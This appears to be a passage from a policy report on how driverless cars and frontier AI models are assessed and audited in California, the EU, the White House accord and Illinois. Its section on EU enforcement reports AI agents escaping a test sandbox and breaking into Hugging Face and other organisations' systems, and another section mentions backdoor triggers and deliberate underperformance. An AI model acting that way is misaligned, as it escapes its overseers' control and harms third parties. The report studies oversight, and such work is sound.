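The DMV normally gives 30 days' written notice before acting against a company with a deployment permit, but it can act at once if it finds an imminent hazard or if the company has misrepresented safety information. To have a restriction lifted, the company submits data describing how it has dealt with the problem, so the DMV's decision again relies on evidence from the company that stands to benefit.

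Since July 2026, a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a notice of noncompliance, which gives the DMV a record that the company did not write. The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it urgent. When the officer issues it without stopping the car, a copy also goes directly to the DMV. The notice carries no automatic fine.

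Companies with deployment permits must also send the DMV their full federal crash reports, even if NHTSA cancels its own reporting requirement. The DMV can suspend a permit over incorrect or misleading information in any of these submissions. If the rule had existed in 2023, the DMV could have acted on the omission in Cruise's written report to NHTSA, without any argument about who saw which part of a video.

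Each car must record sensor data for at least 30 seconds before a collision, but this requirement doesn't cover what Cruise concealed, which was what its car did after the collision. The DMV could still get that information by requesting other footage and a full description of the incident. It would be simpler to require the recorder to keep running until someone has attended to the car.

### Waymo's crash rates

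Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, has driven far enough for its crash rate to be informative. Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared 56.7 million miles without a human driver, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers in the same places. Waymo's cars had:

- 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury
- 92% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian
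- 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions

There were few serious crashes, so the 85% figure has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 39% to 99%. Waymo employees wrote the paper, but it passed peer review at the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Waymo later extended the comparison on its safety website to 127 million miles, up to September 2025, and still reported about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes and 80% fewer injury crashes of any kind.

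A second study, by researchers from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, counted nine property-damage insurance claims and two injury claims over 25.3 million miles. They would have expected 78 and 26 from human drivers. Claims are harder for a company to influence because the people who file them have a strong incentive to report a crash. However, the study was not fully independent, since Swiss Re worked on it with Waymo.

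#### What the federal reports let outsiders check

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. It publishes much of the data, and Waymo lists the matching federal report numbers on its website, so anyone can look for a serious crash that appears in one list but not the other. Like the fuel meters in European cars, these reports record how the product performs in ordinary use.

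A company could still leave out a crash or, as Cruise did, the worst part of one. But a crash involving another person usually has a witness, and often results in a police report or an insurance claim. Mileage has no similar outside evidence and isn't in the federal reports, so an outsider who counts Waymo's crashes still has to rely on Waymo for the number of miles.

The new California rules help a little here, because companies with deployment permits must report their miles to the DMV every quarter. The company still supplies the number, but it could lose its permit for reporting a false one. Moderate errors would also have a limited effect on the result. If Waymo had driven 20% fewer miles than it claimed, an 80% reduction in injury crashes would shrink to 75%.

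NHTSA relaxed its crash-reporting order in June 2025. Companies now have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes, and they no longer need to report very minor ones. This makes small collisions harder to track over time but should have little effect on injury comparisons.

#### Is the comparison fair?

Critics have questioned the human crash rate used in the comparison more than Waymo's crash count. Many human crashes are never reported to police, while Waymo has to report nearly all of its own. The Waymo researchers therefore raise the human injury rate, using a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without this adjustment, an 80% reduction would become about 71%, so it makes Waymo look somewhat better but can't explain most of the difference. The researchers also find a large reduction in crashes in which an airbag opened, a comparison that needs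 no such correction.

Another objection is that Waymo chooses where to drive. The researchers reply that they weight the figures for human drivers towards the parts of each city where Waymo's cars spend their time. This accounts for location better than for weather or time of day. Their results describe ordinary streets rather than motorways, where Waymo began offering trips to the public only in November 2025.

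The average for human drivers includes drunk drivers and people in old cars without modern safety equipment. A driverless car can beat that average and still be worse than a sober driver in a new car. The Swiss Re study partly tested this by limiting one comparison to recent car models, and the reductions were nearly as large, at 86% for property damage and 90% for injuries. The study did not separate out drunk drivers.

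Even 127 million miles are too few to show whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers do. At the average US rate, human drivers would have had only one or two fatal crashes over that distance. The results also apply only to Waymo. A new company that completes California's mileage requirement could hold the same permit with almost no comparable evidence.

Crash rates can also miss dangerous behaviour that hasn't yet hurt anyone. In late 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses 19 times since the start of the school year. Several of these incidents happened after Waymo had updated its software to fix the problem, and the company issued a software recall that December. None of the incidents injured a child, so none appeared in the injury statistics. The district found them because its buses carry their own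 cameras.

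## Self-assessment and outside evaluators in European Union AI law

In California, the DMV has to approve a driverless car before the public can ride in it. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, lets companies release most AI products without anyone's approval. The company usually assesses the product itself, and the authorities can step in afterwards.

The EU AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and general-purpose models. An AI system is a tool for some purpose, such as ranking job applicants. The strictest rules for these systems apply to those the Act classes as high-risk. A general-purpose model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can serve many purposes. Developers of the most capable models have extra duties because these models could cause harm on a large scale.

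### Two routes to market for high-risk systems

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider (the Act's term for the developer) must complete a conformity assessment. Under the first route, called internal control, the provider does the whole assessment itself, following Annex VI to the Act. Under the second, a notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, and then keeps the quality system under surveillance, as the European Commission's *Annex VII* sets out. The route depends on the use, according to the European Commission's *Article 43*:

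| Use | Who assesses the system | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics, such as face recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied the official standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Infrastructure, education, jobs, essential services, policing, migration, courts | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| AI safety components in products such as medical devices | Whoever assesses the product under existing law, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

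European standards organisations write harmonised standards at the Commission's request. Data Protection Report (2026) explains that a provider that follows one is legally presumed to meet the Act's requirements. Biometrics providers must use a notified body until such a standard or an official substitute exists. After that, a provider that applies it in full may assess itself, so publishing a standard could reduce outside checking.

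A provider that needs a notified body may choose any of them and pays for the work, much as carmakers chose and paid their testing firms, except that a public authority assesses biometric systems for the police, immigration or asylum authorities, or EU institutions. Besides reading the paperwork, a notified body can demand further tests, and it runs tests itself if the provider's don't satisfy it.

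The provider also has some say in whether the high-risk rules apply. It can conclude that a system on the Act's list poses no significant risk, but it must then document its reasoning before the sale and register the system. National authorities can ask to see the documentation. For AI in a regulated product, whether the rules apply depends partly on whether the AI has a safety function, which in turn depends on the purpose the provider gives it.

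#### Why the provider assesses itself

The Act's preamble explains why EU lawmakers relied on self-assessment and limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase". Professional certifiers know product safety, but AI used in hiring or education poses different kinds of risk. The Commission can extend assessment by notified bodies to the other listed uses, but first it must consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether there are enough notified bodies.

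The shortage of assessors for the Pentagon's cybersecurity programme suggests the worry about capacity is realistic. The argument about experience is weaker, because certifiers won't gain much experience with hiring tools while developers aren't required to use a certifier. The Commission will also struggle to judge how well self-assessment works unless somebody independently tests a sample of the systems that passed.

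In 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. The rules had been due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for AI in products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the extra burden on companies to late standards and to national governments' delays in setting up the assessment system.

The regulation also allows notified bodies that already assess products such as medical devices to assess the AI in them, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the rules for AI in products start to apply. To continue after that, these bodies will need a designation under the AI Act, which they can apply for at any time.

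#### A hiring tool, from test to CE mark

Suppose a company wants to sell software that ranks job applicants. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists employment screening among the uses whose rules start in December 2027. The company can't claim that its tool is low-risk, because the Act always treats a listed system as high-risk if it profiles people. It then goes through these steps:

1. It sets up a quality management system, with written procedures for designing the tool, handling data, testing and dealing with faults. Smaller companies can use a simplified version.
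2. It chooses how to measure accuracy and bias, sets its own pass marks and tests the tool.
3. It writes the technical documentation, which includes the test results.
4. It carries out the checks in Annex VI, which Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces. The company confirms that its quality system meets the Act's requirements, examines its own documentation to see whether the tool does too, and verifies that its development process matches the documentation.
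5. It signs an EU declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the tool in an EU database. It can then start selling.

No outsider takes part in any of this. The fourth step is a document review and doesn't require anyone to repeat the tests. The declaration is an attestation because the company takes legal responsibility for meeting the requirements.

The second step leaves the company the most freedom. Suppose it tests the tool on 1,000 men and 1,000 women, including 300 well-qualified people in each group, and the tool shortlists 300 men and 270 women. If women's chance of being shortlisted must be at least 80% of men's, the tool passes, at 90%. But suppose the shortlist includes 240 of the well-qualified men and only 180 of the well-qualified women. A well-qualified woman's chance is then 75% of a well-qualified man's, so the tool fails if the same 80% pass mark is applied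 only to well-qualified candidates.

The Act requires the company to choose its measures and thresholds in advance, which should prevent it from picking the ones that give the better result. But the evidence of when it chose them is in the company's own records. A harmonised standard could help by prescribing the measure.

After the sale, national authorities can demand the documentation and fine a provider that breaks the rules. If the provider substantially modifies the tool, it must repeat the assessment. For a system that keeps learning after its release, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't require a new one. The CE mark on a hiring tool means that its maker has tested it, though an employer who sees the mark may assume that somebody independent did.

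### General-purpose models with systemic risk

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The provider must tell the Commission about such a model, evaluate it, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025. Unlike a drug or a car, the model doesn't need approval before release.

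The Act describes these duties only briefly, and the details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must show in some other way that it meets them.

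#### The model report

The Safety and Security chapter turns many of the promises in companies' own safety policies into commitments that a regulator can follow up on. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what an AI company's policy might look like under the Code, though METR warns that its draft may not fully comply.

The company must always assess four risks: cyberattacks, biological, chemical and similar weapons, loss of control over the model, and large-scale manipulation of people. It runs lighter tests during development. In METR's draft, each doubling of the effective computing power used in training is one trigger for these tests. Before release, the company does a full assessment and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

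The company then describes the assessment and its safety measures in a model report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. In the report, the company must also justify its decision to release the model. The AI Office therefore gets a more detailed account than the public does from a system card, but the company can start selling the model before the office approves the report. Under METR's draft, the company would repeat the full assessment of its most capable model at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a better model is due within a month.

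The Code doesn't set the level at which a risk becomes unacceptable, so the developer that wants to release a model also decides what counts as passing, as with the companies' own release rules. In METR's example for cyberattacks, a model reaches a risk tier when it can solve half of the hacking problems that take a typical expert eight hours, but METR adds that developers can define their tiers differently.

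#### When an outsider has to test the model

A signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test each model for systemic risks, in addition to its own tests, unless one of the Code's two exceptions applies.

The first is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. Broadly, the new model must do no better than the earlier one on the relevant tests, and the company must not know of any other difference that makes it more dangerous. This is sensible for a minor update, which would otherwise take up evaluators' time for little benefit. But the company's own tests may be the only evidence that the two models are similar, and if those tests missed a new ability, the company won't hire the outside evaluator who might have found it.

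The second exception applies if the company searches early enough and still can't find a qualified evaluator. It may then go ahead without one, but must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Few organisations can do this work, so the exception could apply often. When there is an evaluator, the company selects it, which gives the evaluator some reason to please the company, as the auditors in Gujarat had before the reform.

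After release, the company must let outside evaluators study its most capable models, unless a model counts as similarly safe. It must also let them see the model's written reasoning and use versions with the fewest safeguards.

ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, has described outside testing of very capable models as an obligation under the Act. Her description goes further than the Act's text, which requires the provider to evaluate the model but doesn't specify who must do so. The requirement to use outsiders comes from the Code. A company that hasn't signed the Code could argue that its own tests are enough, although the Commission might not accept that.

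### What evaluators can find with different levels of access

An evaluator who can only chat with the finished product will miss many of its dangers. The Code requires companies to give evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access, each of which includes everything in the level before it.

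| Level | What the evaluator gets | What that helps to reveal |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Use of the model before release, including versions that don't refuse requests; the model's written reasoning; basic facts about its training and safeguards | Obvious dangers, and whether the model failed at a task or merely declined to do it |
| AL2 | The ability to train the model further; the probabilities behind its answers; the responses of its safety filters; details of the company's test methods | Abilities that ordinary questions don't bring out, rare answers and weak points in the safeguards |
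| AL3 | The model's internal calculations; full internal test reports and transcripts | Hidden triggers for bad behaviour, deliberate underperformance and mistakes in the company's tests |

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator with AL1 access who asks the question 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. An evaluator with AL2 access can read the answer's probability directly from the model, if they think to look for it. Missing such an answer matters for a product that millions of people use, because a rare answer comes up far more often with a thousand times as many users.

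More of one kind of access doesn't always make up for a lack of another. Charnock and colleagues point out that a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave when its input contains a secret trigger, is very hard to find from the outside, even with the complete training data, because the evaluator would have to guess the trigger. An evaluator who can examine the model's internal calculations may be able to detect it without guessing.

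Charnock and colleagues believe that AL1 is the minimum under the Code and that companies could offer AL2 today. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried full internal access on a closed commercial model. They concede that the Code is open to interpretation and that companies may give evaluators more access than the public record shows.

#### Time and secrecy

The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, got a week or less. This doesn't prove a breach, because the Code doesn't require 20 days in every case. But evaluators with so little time generally can't design new tests or repeat ones that failed, so they have to rely on existing methods that are likely to find only the obvious problems.

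A longer evaluation can delay a release. If the company keeps changing the model in the meantime, the evaluator may also spend four weeks on a version that customers will never use.

Companies also worry that an evaluator with deep access might work out details of a model's design, leak a way around its safeguards, or carry knowledge to a rival that it also tests. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks by keeping the model on their own servers, limiting what each evaluator can see, and recording what the evaluator does. These measures take up staff time, but other industries already use similar ones for outside inspections.

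The evaluator also needs to know what the company found. OpenAI once attested to METR that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's internal results. That is better than nothing, and a false statement would be embarrassing, but METR couldn't check it without seeing the results. The AL3 package would let an evaluator look for a bad run the company left out.

### What the Commission can do after release

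The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes discussions with companies, which it calls technical compliance dialogues, as its "first tool of choice". If those aren't enough, it can:

- request information from the provider
- request access to the model and evaluate it
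- require the provider to reduce a risk
- restrict the model's sale, or have the provider withdraw or recall it
- fine the provider

Fortune (2026) reports that the Commission can also interview a company's staff during an investigation, which could reveal test results that the company left out of its report.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. In *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, Stan (2026) adds that the Commission can evaluate models before release. However, a company can release a model without waiting for the Commission to evaluate it.

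Suppose a company with a turnover of €20 billion uses a false report to release a model and gains €1 billion. The largest possible fine is €600 million. If the Commission also withdraws the model and the company loses the entire gain, the false report stops being profitable once the chance of detection reaches 1/1.6, or about 63%. If the Commission only imposes the fine, the company is still €400 million better off even when detection is certain.

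The power to take a model off the market is therefore a bigger threat to a large company than the fine. It is also harder to use, since a withdrawal would hurt every European business that relies on the model. Regulators can require a specific fix instead, just as California's DMV can now shrink a driverless fleet instead of suspending a permit.

### The first months of enforcement

The Commission used its new powers within weeks. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies in dealings with the AI Office, dates the first requests for information to 24 August (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Two days later, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the Commission had sent requests to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia.

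Most of these companies apparently got questions about copyright and training data. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes a separate set of questions about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission hasn't named the companies that received this set. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), Virkkunen said the Commission left out some providers because it had already been in close dialogue with them.

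By November all the companies had answered, and the AI Office was analysing their replies. It hadn't published any findings about how the companies use outside evaluators.

#### Incidents during the companies' own tests

Meanwhile, attention had shifted to harm caused by the testing itself. In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were apparently looking for information to help them do well on the test. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had got into other organisations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*.

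In October, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about these incidents. Some press reports called this an investigation, but in November Virkkunen described investigations as a possible next step. On 6 November the AI Office sent both companies further questions. According to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, it asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, which models were responsible and how the companies had changed their practices.

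Virkkunen said that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. This is a problem for any system based on self-assessment, because even an honest report can leave out what the company never noticed.

#### Does the Act cover testing?

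The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers question whether the Act covers these incidents. A Commission official replied that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* predicts that this broad reading will lead to legal disputes.

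The Commission has some support for its position. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that attacks a real company is acting outside the laboratory. METR's draft also quotes Commission guidelines under which a provider's duty to assess systemic risk starts with the model's main training run. But OpenAI didn't intend to test its agents on Hugging Face, and guidelines can't override an exemption in the Act. No court has decided the question.

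If the companies' lawyers win, the Commission might have no power over a developer whose self-run safety evaluations are dangerous, even though it could punish one for releasing a dangerous model.

### Complaints from both sides

When Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025, it argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Google signed, but warned that parts of the Code could slow approvals and expose trade secrets. Meta's complaint about uncertainty has some merit, because much depends on undefined words such as "appropriate". But refusing to sign doesn't give Meta any more certainty, because it must then convince the AI Office that some other approach meets the same duties.

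Civil society groups argue that the rules demand too little proof. In November 2026 The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, with two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, sent an open letter to EU leaders. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises its main complaint, which is that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. The letter asks the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about matters such as computing power and test results, and to follow up its questions with evaluations, fines and withdrawals where necessary. (One of the researchers behind the proposed access levels works at Pour Demain.)

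The Commission is already doing part of this. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission said in September that it was building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. It was also adding 38 people to the AI Office. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that the Office has a confidential channel for whistleblowers and is supported by 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser.

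By early December 2026, however, the Commission had publicly used only its power to ask questions. It hadn't announced an evaluation of its own, a restriction on any model or a fine. Four months is a short time for a regulator to build a case, and companies may be improving their practices in private discussions with the AI Office. But outsiders can't see those discussions, and a company deciding how carefully to test its next model hasn't yet seen the Commission catch a bad report.

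## Outside audits in the White House accord and US state laws

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's AI Act, but six AI companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors, and Illinois will require the largest developers to do so from 2028. California has written rules for the auditors themselves. All of these measures leave the choice of auditor to the developer, whereas the Gujarat trial took that choice away from the audited firms.

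### What six companies promised

President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI.) Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models during training and deployment, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and prevents them from getting into other systems.
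2. An internal team checks that these controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the arrangement and receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

The accord gives the auditor the fairly narrow task of assessing whether the controls are "operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. If a company designs a filter to block 90% of requests for help with a weapon, and it does, the filter is operating as intended even though one request in ten gets through. To find the filter inadequate, the auditor would need a standard for how much it should block, and the accord doesn't provide one.

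Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also doesn't establish a common auditor or testing method. The text allows for "an independent external auditor or evaluator", so one company could pay for a review of its records and another for new tests, and both would have kept their promise.

On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies and agreed some deadlines, according to CNA:

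| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the outside auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have the independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The auditor can therefore start work a month before the company must have minimum standards to audit against. The board committee may meet on the day those standards are due, when it could check that they exist but not how well they work.

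The published schedule gives no date for the first audit report and doesn't specify whether anyone outside the company will see it. The accord also doesn't define "independent," set a minimum level of access for the auditor, or specify which findings should delay a release.

Breaking the accord carries no penalty either. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding, so F in the deterrence formula is mostly embarrassment. The accord says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Crowell & Moring observe that the models have become much more powerful since President Biden obtained similar voluntary promises in 2023.

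Still, the accord has some value. Meta signed it after refusing to sign the EU's code of practice, and a public deadline makes it more awkward for a company to hire no auditor. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could eventually fill some of the gaps. But plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits alleging that the companies coordinated to slow AI development, so the companies' lawyers may be wary of detailed joint rules.

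### Government testing before release

In June 2026, three months before the accord, Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before public release. Government testers have an advantage over hired auditors because they don't depend on the developer for their pay.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office that evaluates AI models, was already doing some of this testing. It had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and in May it announced expanded agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) accepted that CAISI's security tests might be rigorous but doubted their independence, noting that they rested on voluntary agreements and that CAISI described itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. She also argued, a month before the order, that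 a review with no consequences would not be meaningful oversight.

If a government review can't block a release, the developer has less reason to prepare the model specially for the test or to hide its weaknesses. The government may then get a truer picture of the model, but it has to persuade the developer to act on the findings.

On 4 August, the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies to settle how the reviews would work. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the result was a voluntary framework, and that the government has annoyed smaller AI developers by keeping it private.

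The case of the health-record vendor accused of typing the 16 tested drug codes into its software shows why test questions should be kept secret. But the government could keep them secret and still publish which models it reviews, how long a review takes and what happens after a bad result. A small developer that doesn't know these rules can't plan a release around them. Outsiders also know little about what the reviews have found since August, or whether any of them has changed or delayed a release.

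### Illinois requires an annual audit

Illinois's SB 315 is the first US law to require outside audits of large AI developers. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records that it passed the state House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The audit duty applies to developers of such models that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

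Parts of the law, including whistleblower protections, take effect in January 2027. From 1 January 2028, a large developer must publish and follow a safety framework and hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that a developer that later grows past the revenue threshold gets 90 days before the duty applies.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the audit's results. The auditor must also have experience working with people who understand the safety of frontier models.

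#### What the auditor checks

The framework must describe how the developer sets its danger thresholds, tests its models, applies safeguards and uses outside evaluators. The law doesn't say what the thresholds should be, so a developer that writes an undemanding framework and follows it can get a good audit report. Anthropic's yearly outside review similarly covers whether the company followed its own procedure.

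But the audit also covers some duties that the developer can't write for itself. For each new frontier model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents.

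If a developer ran a test for dangerous abilities five times, got four worrying results and published only the fifth, an auditor with the full records could find the missing runs and report that the summary was misleading. This may be the most useful part of the law, but it depends on auditors checking the developer's test records as well as its policies.

The law doesn't require the auditor to run any tests. An auditor with the right expertise might notice that the developer's tests were weak, but couldn't tell from the records what the model can really do.

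The audit is also limited to catastrophic risk, and the law doesn't cover harms such as a biased hiring tool. Illinois defines catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single qualifying incident. Qualifying incidents include a model helping to make weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack unsupervised, or escaping its developer's control.

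#### Who sees the report and what follows

The auditor's report must state whether the developer substantially complied, describe any material departures and assess its internal controls. It must also list the people who carried out the audit and disclose any conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

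The developer makes the redactions itself. It may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law, and must normally explain what kind of material it removed and why. Officials who ask for the report also get a version with these redactions, so they might not see the auditor's most serious criticism if it concerns a technical detail that the developer regards as a trade secret.

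The developer may also require the auditor to work on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. These rules make sense for documents that a rival or a foreign government would like to steal, but they also make it harder to check the auditor's work later, because the auditor may have few records to show.

A bad report doesn't automatically stop a release or require the developer to withdraw a model. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for later violations, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Private citizens can't sue under the law.

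The $3 million fine is 0.6% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered. If a misleading report helped a developer gain $100 million from a release and the fine was the only consequence, the developer would be $97 million better off even if it was certain to be caught. Publishing the audit's findings could deter developers more than the fine, because customers and investors can read that an auditor found a breach. A developer facing lawsuits over harm from its model would also have to explain that finding in court.

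A developer can satisfy parts of the Illinois law by complying with equivalent federal rules, if Illinois designates them. Those rules must require independent outside audits. The White House accord is voluntary, so it doesn't seem to qualify.

### California regulates the auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California bills on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. Neither requires a developer to have an audit.

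SB 813 creates a category of auditor called an independent verification organisation. By January 2028, a state agency must set the criteria for qualifying. Applicants must submit the tests, measures and methods they propose to use. The agency must also set procedures for suspending or removing an organisation for misrepresentation, conflicts of interest or poor records. According to the final text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the organisation may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

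A developer might voluntarily hire an outside auditor to help defend itself in court. Under the law, an audit carried out to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. Under an earlier version, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), if a private body designated by the attorney general had certified the product, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise.

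That version would have tied a valuable new reward to certification. A certificate that protected a developer against a $500 million claim would be worth far more than any auditor's fee, so the developer would have had a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier. The final version gives developers less reason to do that, but also less reason to get an audit at all.

The other law, AB 1405, makes auditors register with the state. From January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a covered AI audit without registering. A covered audit is one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems an AI product needs in order to comply with state law. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) includes these rules on independence:

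- An auditor can't audit a company if a financial, business, employment or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A reasonable fee for the audit doesn't count by itself.
- An auditor can't evaluate a system or control that it designed or ran for the company.
- Staff can't seek or negotiate a job with the company while they are working on its audit.
- Nobody may work on an audit if they had significant responsibility for its subject at the company in the previous 12 months.

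An earlier version would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit. Under the final law, they can apply as soon as their part of the audit ends. Licensed accountants may follow their own profession's independence rules instead.

Under AB 1405, the auditor gives its report to the company it audited, and no one is required to publish it. The auditor must disclose in the report any important gaps in the evidence or access it received, and must keep the documents supporting its results for ten years. If the auditor breaks the rules, the state can remove it from the registry after giving it a chance to fix the problem, and can refer the case to the attorney general.

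The two laws prepare California for audits that other laws may require later. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a research group, told MLex (2026) that more rules were likely to follow and that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". California's existing law on frontier models, SB 53, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but not to undergo an annual audit.

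New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, doesn't require an outside audit either. Its other duties resemble those in California and Illinois, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws together as a de facto national standard. DLA Piper (2026) uses a similar phrase about the disclosure rules. Of the three laws, however, only Illinois's requires an outside audit.

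| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Auditors that want state designation | Anyone who sells or conducts covered AI audits | Developers of the most advanced models |
| Who chooses and pays the auditor | The developer | The developer, if it wants an audit | Usually the audited company | No annual audit |
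| What the auditor checks | Compliance with the law and the developer's own framework | Risks and controls, using methods the auditor proposed | Controls needed to comply with state law | No annual audit |
| Who sees the report | The public and the state, with redactions | No rule on publication | The audited company | No annual audit |
| What follows a bad report | Possible fines, but no automatic effect on a release | Possible use in a lawsuit | No penalty under this law | No annual audit |

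### How a flat fee can reward leniency

Illinois and California prohibit fees that depend on the result of an audit. This rules out the crudest conflict of interest, a bonus for a clean report. But auditors in Gujarat had a reason to please the plants they audited even without a bonus, because a plant could hire someone else the next year.

Suppose an auditor's contract pays it a flat $2 million a year, whatever it finds. If the auditor expects to lose the next five years' work by writing a critical report, it still has $10 million at stake. To remove this incentive, a state would have to assign auditors itself or make them hard to dismiss, and neither state does either.

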